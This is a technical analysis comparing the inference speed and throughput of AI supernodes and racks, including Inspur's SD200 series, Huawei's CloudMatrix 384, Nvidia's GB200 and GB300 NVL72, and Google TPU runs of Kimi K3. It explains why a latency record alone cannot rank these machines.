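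Context length could affect the time per token. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 keeps a record of fixed size however long the conversation gets. The other 24 read data for every earlier token. SemiAnalysis tests K3 on recorded coding sessions with a median of 142,000 input tokens per turn. At that length, those 24 layers would have to read almost 2 GB at 8 bits, which would add 2 milliseconds to every token on a single card but next to nothing when spread over 128 cards. 李 does not give the context length used for the 5.85-millisecond figure.

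### Sixteen TPUs on the same model

Two days after Inspur's launch, Inferact, a company founded by the original vLLM team, released code that runs Kimi K3 on 16 of Google's TPU v7 chips. With this setup, the model reached 709 tokens per second for one user, or 1.41 milliseconds per token, compared with 452 tokens per second on 16 Nvidia GB200s running vLLM. The code is open, so anyone with access to the chips can repeat the test.

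Inferact took fusion further than Inspur by putting all 92 expert layers into one kernel, so the chip can fetch weights for the next layer while it calculates the current one. It has room for those weights because each TPU core has 64 megabytes of on-chip memory under the program's direct control. According to 网易, a GPU divides its on-chip memory among more than a hundred units with a little over 200 kilobytes each, too little to store much in advance. If Inspur's cards are built like GPUs, this limit would explain why Inspur only fused each module separately.

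The 709 figure depends on speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. Checking five tokens takes much less time than producing five one at a time, because the chips read many of the weights only once. Inferact used DSpark, which drafts a whole block of tokens at once. Novita AI's *Scaling Kimi Inference with DSpark Speculative Decoding in vLLM* describes two additions that improve the draft. One accounts for how neighbouring tokens depend on each other, and the other estimates which predictions the large model will accept.

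Inferact's result is about four times as fast as Inspur's, but the machines themselves may be much closer in speed. If the large model kept an average of four tokens per pass, each pass on the TPUs took about 5.6 milliseconds, almost the same as on the SD200 Ultra if Inspur did not use speculative decoding. If Inspur did use it, the Ultra is much slower per pass. Inspur could have used it, since vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for DSpark on K3 in July, two months before Inspur's launch.

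| | SD200 | SD200 Ultra | Inferact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 |
| Chips | 64 unnamed Chinese | 128 unnamed Chinese | 16 Google TPU v7 |
| Time per output token | 4.77 ms | 5.85 ms | 1.41 ms |
| Tokens per second, one user | 210 | 171 | 709 |
| Batch size | Not reported | Not reported | Low, exact size not reported |
| Context length | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
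| Precision | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Speculative decoding | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

A TPU v7 reads 7.38 TB per second, so 16 of them read 118 TB per second, slightly less than 128 cards at the assumed 1 TB per second each. If that assumption is about right, Inspur needed eight times as many chips for about the same bandwidth, and it has to synchronize all of them.

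### The Ultra in service

On 4 December 2026, 积算科技 (2026), or Jisuan Technology, a Beijing company with a platform for selling tokens, announced that it was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro on the SD200 Ultra. It is unclear whether Jisuan has ties to Inspur. If it does, its use of the machine is weaker evidence of demand than an independent customer's would be.

Moonshot had released the weights of K3.1 Pro only a month earlier. Its files are the same size as K3's, so it fits wherever K3 did. But Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot replaced the attention method in 24 layers, which now select up to 2,048 earlier tokens instead of consulting all of them. The fused operators for those layers would have needed rewriting, though most of the others could probably stay. The 5.85 millisecond figure is for K3, and K3.1 Pro may run at a different speed.

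Neither 李 nor 中财网 gives a price, an order or a shipment figure for any SD200. Moonshot's prices give some idea of what such a machine can earn. 虎嗅's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro costs 13 yuan per million input tokens and 68 yuan per million output tokens, down from 20 and 100 for K3. A single user receiving 171 tokens per second around the clock would bring in about 1,000 yuan a day for output, plus input charges. Large supernodes can cost on the order of 100 million yuan, so an operator has to serve many users at once to recover that. Inspur's records don't show how fast the Ultra is under those conditions.

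### HC1000 and HC2000

Inspur has a separate line for buyers who care most about cost per token. 李 distinguishes "capability" computing, where the SD200 Ultra runs the largest models quickly, from "capacity" computing, which produces as many tokens as possible for the money. Large batches lower the cost per token but don't make the model respond faster, and customers who can wait longer for output don't need to pay for a fast network linking 128 cards.

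The capacity line began with the HC1000. Pandaily's *Inspur Launches New AI Server* (2025) reported Inspur's claim that inference could cost as little as 1 yuan per million tokens, but did not name the model. Liu Jun said that accelerators typically use only 5% to 10% of their computing capacity in inference, compared with more than 50% in training. Inspur breaks the computation into parts and gives each part the resources it needs. Liu said this could raise the share by up to 5.7 times, which would bring inference roughly to the level of training.

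The HC2000, announced in September 2026 alongside the Ultra, extends this to different kinds of chips. It can run prefill, decode and the expert calculations on separate types of chip, each chosen for its task. In a release on PR Newswire's Chinese service (美通社), Inspur advertised ten times the token output for the same investment. 李 repeats the figure without saying what Inspur compared it with.

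## How the SD200 compares with Huawei's CloudMatrix and Nvidia's NVL72

The SD200's main rivals are Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Of the several NVL72 generations, the GB200 and the newer GB300 have public speed measurements. The table gives computing power in PFLOPS (thousand trillion calculations per second). A dash marks a missing figure for Huawei or Nvidia.

| | SD200 | SD200 Ultra | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
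|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 64 | 128 | 384 | 72 | 72 |
| Total accelerator memory | 4 TB | 8 TB | 49 TB | About 13 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory per chip | 64 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB | About 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Link bandwidth per chip, each way | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 392 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Computing power | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 580 PFLOPS at 8 bits | 1,440 PFLOPS, probably at 4 bits | 1.5 times GB200's at 4 bits |
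| Electrical power | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | About 132 kW | – |
| Chip maker | Unnamed, probably a choice | Unnamed, probably a choice | Huawei only | Nvidia only | Nvidia only |
| Measured time per output token | 4.77 ms (Kimi K2.6) | 5.85 ms (Kimi K3) | 14.9 to 49.4 ms (DeepSeek R1) | 3.5 to 56 ms (DeepSeek R1) | 4.3 and 6.2 ms (DeepSeek R1) |

Huawei's memory and link figures come from 蒋 and are for the Ascend 910C. The chip's computing power, about 1.5 PFLOPS, is calculated from the efficiency figures in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

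For the GB200, Nvidia advertised 80 PFLOPS for each of the rack's 18 trays. Its figure of 30 TB of memory includes the host processors' memory, so the table uses 180 GB per chip instead. That figure comes from Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster B200 4U Liquid Cooled* and is for the B200, the version of the chip used in ordinary eight-card servers. The rack's four power shelves supply 33 kW each. Efficiency figures in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI300X* imply about 1.87 kW per chip, which adds up to nearly the same total. The GB300's memory and computing power come from WhatPSU's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Sets New Standards in AI Inference Performance*.

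### Three ways to join the chips

Inspur links accelerators that other companies design, which may let its customers choose between chip makers. Huawei makes the accelerators, the host processors, the network and most of the software itself. That ties the customer to one supplier, but it lets Huawei design the parts to work together.

A CloudMatrix 384 consists of 48 servers in 12 racks, plus four racks that hold only switches. Each server has eight accelerators, four host processors and seven switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links to the switch racks, and together these links carry as much data as the server's internal network. An accelerator can therefore reach one in another rack almost as easily as one in its own server. Zuo and colleagues report that crossing between servers reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Over 120 exchanges per token,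 the added delay is at most about 0.12 milliseconds.

Copper cables can't span 16 racks, so Huawei uses copper for short links and optical fiber for long ones. The optical parts use a lot of electricity. For its next-generation Ascend 960 supernode, Huawei replaced 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 of a new type that sits close to the chip, according to 中关村在线's *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* (2026). Huawei says this saves more than 550 kW, enough to run four GB200 racks.

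Nvidia avoids the problem by fitting 72 stronger chips into one rack, where copper cables are long enough to connect them. Each chip has 18 NVLink ports, and nine switch trays have 144 ports each, exactly enough to connect them all. Each chip reads its memory at 8 TB per second, two and a half times as fast as the 910C. That is above the 6.5 TB per second ceiling in the January 2026 US rule, so the GB200 doesn't qualify for case-by-case export review.

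### CloudMatrix 384 on DeepSeek R1

Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit weights on 256 of the machine's 384 chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. Each Ascend chip contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), so decode used 320 dies, each holding one expert per layer. R1 has 256 selectable experts per layer, so the other 64 dies held spare copies of these and copies of the expert that every token uses.

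| Users per decode chip | Time per output token | Output tokens per second, per decode chip |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 |
| 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 |

All three runs used 4,096-token prompts and 256-token answers. Generating each answer a little over three times as fast reduced output by 72%. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the conversations took up less memory, and a chip produced 2,733 tokens per second at 46.8 milliseconds per token.

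Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow wrote the paper, so these are a vendor's own results, and they assume that 70% of the speculative guesses are right. But they are much more informative than Inspur's because Huawei published the test conditions. Huawei's 14.9 milliseconds is slower than Inspur's 4.77, but Huawei was serving 1,280 conversations at the time, and Inspur may have been serving only one.

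赵 and 董 (2026) report in *Kimi K3杀疯海外，国产超节点集体亮相，中国AI合力出击* that customers had put more than 750 of these machines into commercial use by July 2026. That would be about 288,000 chips. But an industry insider told them that large companies were still only testing supernodes. Both could be true if most of the machines went to computing centres, which a MetaX employee said were MetaX's main customers until recently.

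Huawei showed its successor to CloudMatrix, the Atlas 950, in Shanghai the same month, with 1,024 chips. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) gives its computing power as 1,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 2,000 at 4 bits. That is about 1 PFLOPS per chip at 8 bits, less than the 910C, so the 8-bit gain over CloudMatrix comes entirely from having more chips. The Ascend 960 supernode, which Huawei announced on 17 September 2026, goes up to 4,096 chips and 8,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits.

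### The NVL72 at different speeds

SemiAnalysis runs an open-source benchmark called InferenceX, which measures a system at many loads instead of reporting one record. On 22 May 2026 it tested the GB200 NVL72 on DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights, speculative decoding, and prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives these results, among others:

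| Users at once | Tokens per second, each user | Time per output token | Tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 286 | 3.49 ms | 61 |
| 180 | 164 | 6.08 ms | 1,149 |
| 2,253 | 91 | 10.99 ms | 7,698 |
| 4,301 | 43 | 23.10 ms | 12,660 |

These figures look far better than Huawei's, partly because SemiAnalysis counts input as well as output tokens, though it also divides the total by all the chips, including those that do prefill. The 23.1-millisecond run used 24 chips, 16 of them for decode. Half of its tokens were output, so each decode chip produced roughly 9,500 output tokens per second, almost ten times Huawei's 974 at a similar speed.

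Much of that gap comes from the test conditions. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GB200 NVL72 · Precision Comparison*, going from 8-bit to 4-bit precision multiplied the GB200's output by about 2.2 at 75 tokens per second per user. Shorter prompts and longer answers multiplied Huawei's output by about 1.4. After adjusting for both, Nvidia's chip is still about three times as productive as Huawei's. The estimate is rough because both adjustments come from runs at other speeds, and Nvidia's software had almost a year longer to improve. A full CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as an NVL72 rack, so at equal precision it could still produce more in total.

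The GB300 improves on the GB200 mostly when each user receives tokens at a moderate speed. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, SemiAnalysis found that at 162 tokens per second per user, the GB300 produced 5,394 tokens per second per chip and the GB200 produced 4,192. At 231 tokens per second per user, the GB300 produced 1,065 per chip and the GB200 produced 1,012.

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps the 72-chip layout and has 20.7 TB of memory, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia was shipping the racks and that CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius had them running.

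Nvidia advertises ten times as many tokens per megawatt for the Vera Rubin NVL72 as for the GB200, according to Hsiao (2026), *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72 and custom Vera*. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, measured the same ratio on DeepSeek R1 at an equal speed per user. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, Nvidia has also promised to submit results to InferenceX, which would let outsiders check the claim.

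### Equal latency, unequal output

Time per token can't rank these machines, and the clearest evidence is SemiAnalysis's comparison of the GB200 rack with ordinary B200 servers. The chips are closely related, and both systems were tested with the same model, precision, prompt length and inference software. When each user received a token every 8 milliseconds, or 125 per second, the rack produced 4,130 tokens per second per chip and the servers produced 941. A million tokens cost about 15 cents on the rack and 58 cents on the servers.

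The difference comes from the network. Each chip can send 50 GB per second between ordinary servers, compared with 900 GB per second inside the rack. At moderate speeds, the rack can spread the experts over 32 chips and do most of the communication while the chips are calculating. On the slower network, communication takes too long to fit within the calculation time.

The rack's advantage disappears at very high speeds, falling to 1.9 times at 175 tokens per second per user and 1.3 times at 200. At 250, the ordinary servers are slightly ahead. The rack's fastest settings spread the experts over only eight chips, which an ordinary server can do just as well. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison* shows the same pattern for the newer B300, which produced less than half as much per chip as the GB200 rack at the middle speed tested but slightly more at 231 tokens per second per user.

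Inspur's records of 171 and 210 tokens per second fall in the range where small increases in speed per user greatly reduce a chip's total output. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis measured 18,646 tokens per second per GB200 chip when each user received 150 tokens per second, and 3,017 when each received 200.

At 5.85 milliseconds per token, each of the SD200 Ultra's 128 chips would have produced 1.3 tokens per second if the test had one user, or 171 if it had 128 users. Inspur could have reported the same latency record in either case, despite the 128-fold difference in output.

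### Large models on eight chips

Kimi K3 doesn't always need a supernode. In July 2026, 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) described a test on one server with eight Nvidia B300s. The server had about 2.3 TB of accelerator memory, enough for K3's 1.56 TB of weights with some to spare. The number of chips needed just to hold those weights depends on the memory of each:

| Memory per chip | Example | Chips needed for K3's weights |
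|---|---|---|
| 64 GB | SD200 | 25 |
| 128 GB | CloudMatrix 384 | 13 |
| 180 GB | B200 server | 9 |
| 288 GB | B300 server | 6 |

An eight-chip B200 server falls just short. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more cards therefore makes sense for chips like Inspur's, but fewer cards are enough with some other chips.

The B300 server was slower than the SD200 Ultra's record. With ten requests at once and prompts of 64,000 tokens, it took 18.6 milliseconds per token using vLLM and 29.9 using SGLang, another open inference program. The prompts were random text, so the draft model's guesses almost always failed, and the server would probably have been faster on real text.

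At 200,000 tokens the order reversed, and SGLang was faster, at 37.3 milliseconds to vLLM's 61.3. SGLang divided each conversation's working record among the eight chips, so each chip had to read only part of it. vLLM couldn't combine that method with speculative decoding. Memory was also limited. vLLM had room for about 2.7 million tokens of conversation in total. SGLang had room for about 917,000, which is less than one conversation at K3's full length of a million tokens.

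Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) was much faster, running a trillion-parameter model at more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single standard server with eight chips. Xiaomi did not name the chips, but they were probably Nvidia's, because it used Nvidia's terms "Tensor Cores" and "warps". Xiaomi offered the service to approved customers for two weeks in June 2026, at three times the normal price.

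The speed came from storing the experts at 4 bits, keeping one program running on the chip throughout, and speculative decoding. On coding tasks, the large model accepted an average of 6.3 tokens per pass. At 1,000 tokens per second, each pass would take about 6.3 milliseconds, not far from Inspur's 4.77 milliseconds on a model of similar size. On agent tasks, the model accepted an average of 4.29 tokens, which would give about 680 tokens per second at the same pass time. A trillion-parameter model can evidently answer quickly on fewer than 64 chips if each chip is powerful enough.

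### Are 64 chips enough?

Chinese suppliers disagree about how large a supernode should be, and they tend to favour the sizes they sell. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at the server maker Sugon, called earlier supernodes over-specified and eight-card servers outdated, according to *环球产业对话之863计划:当AI从“烧钱”走向“算账” 超节点能否实现普惠破局?* on the news site Huanqiu. Sugon was launching a 40-card machine. Peng Li favours 64 cards, the size of MetaX's cabinet.

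Independent evidence supports a size in this range. *UltraEP* (2026) observes that a rack of 64 or more GPUs can often hold all the chips that share a model's experts. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the GB200 never spread the experts over more than 32 chips for decode. *MoFa* (2025) modelled the training of DeepSeek-V3 on clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 chips and found that the time per step differed by less than 4% between supernodes of 32 to 256 chips. That result is only suggestive, because training and inference put different demands on the network. More directly, TechNode reports that Alibaba Cloud already serves Kimi K3 from 64-card units, which it designed for models of up to ten trillion parameters.

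Supporters of larger machines point to agents and long documents. Dong Longfei of Moore Threads, which sells clusters of ten thousand cards, told 杨 that agents were pushing context lengths from 256,000 tokens to a million or more, and that jobs now often ran across hundreds or thousands of cards. Huawei is aiming at models with ten trillion parameters. Its CloudMatrix test also shows how weaker chips can benefit from being used in large numbers. With one expert per die, no die has to run several experts in turn, and 320 dies share the memory reads. K3 has 896 selectable experts per layer, so the same arrangement would take at least 448 two-die Ascend chips.

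Many agents are a weaker reason to build a large supernode than long conversations are. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) distinguishes the total number of chips a job needs from the number that must share one fast network. If each supernode holds a complete copy of the model, an operator can serve more agents by adding supernodes. A larger supernode helps mainly when agents reuse the same material. In CloudMatrix, for example, any chip can fetch the stored record of an earlier prompt from a shared pool of memory.

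The paper's memory estimate leaves out the working records of conversations, so it doesn't show how much long context the machine can hold. The B300 test allows a rough estimate for K3. vLLM reserved about 47 GB on each card for 2.7 million tokens, or 17.5 GB per million. After loading K3, a 64-card SD200 would have about 2.5 TB left, enough for some 140 conversations of a million tokens each, if it stores each record only once and before subtracting the memory the software needs. Models that store more per token need larger machines to hold as many conversations. For the illustrative model in the first section, which uses about 123 GB per million tokens, the SD200 would have room for only 25.
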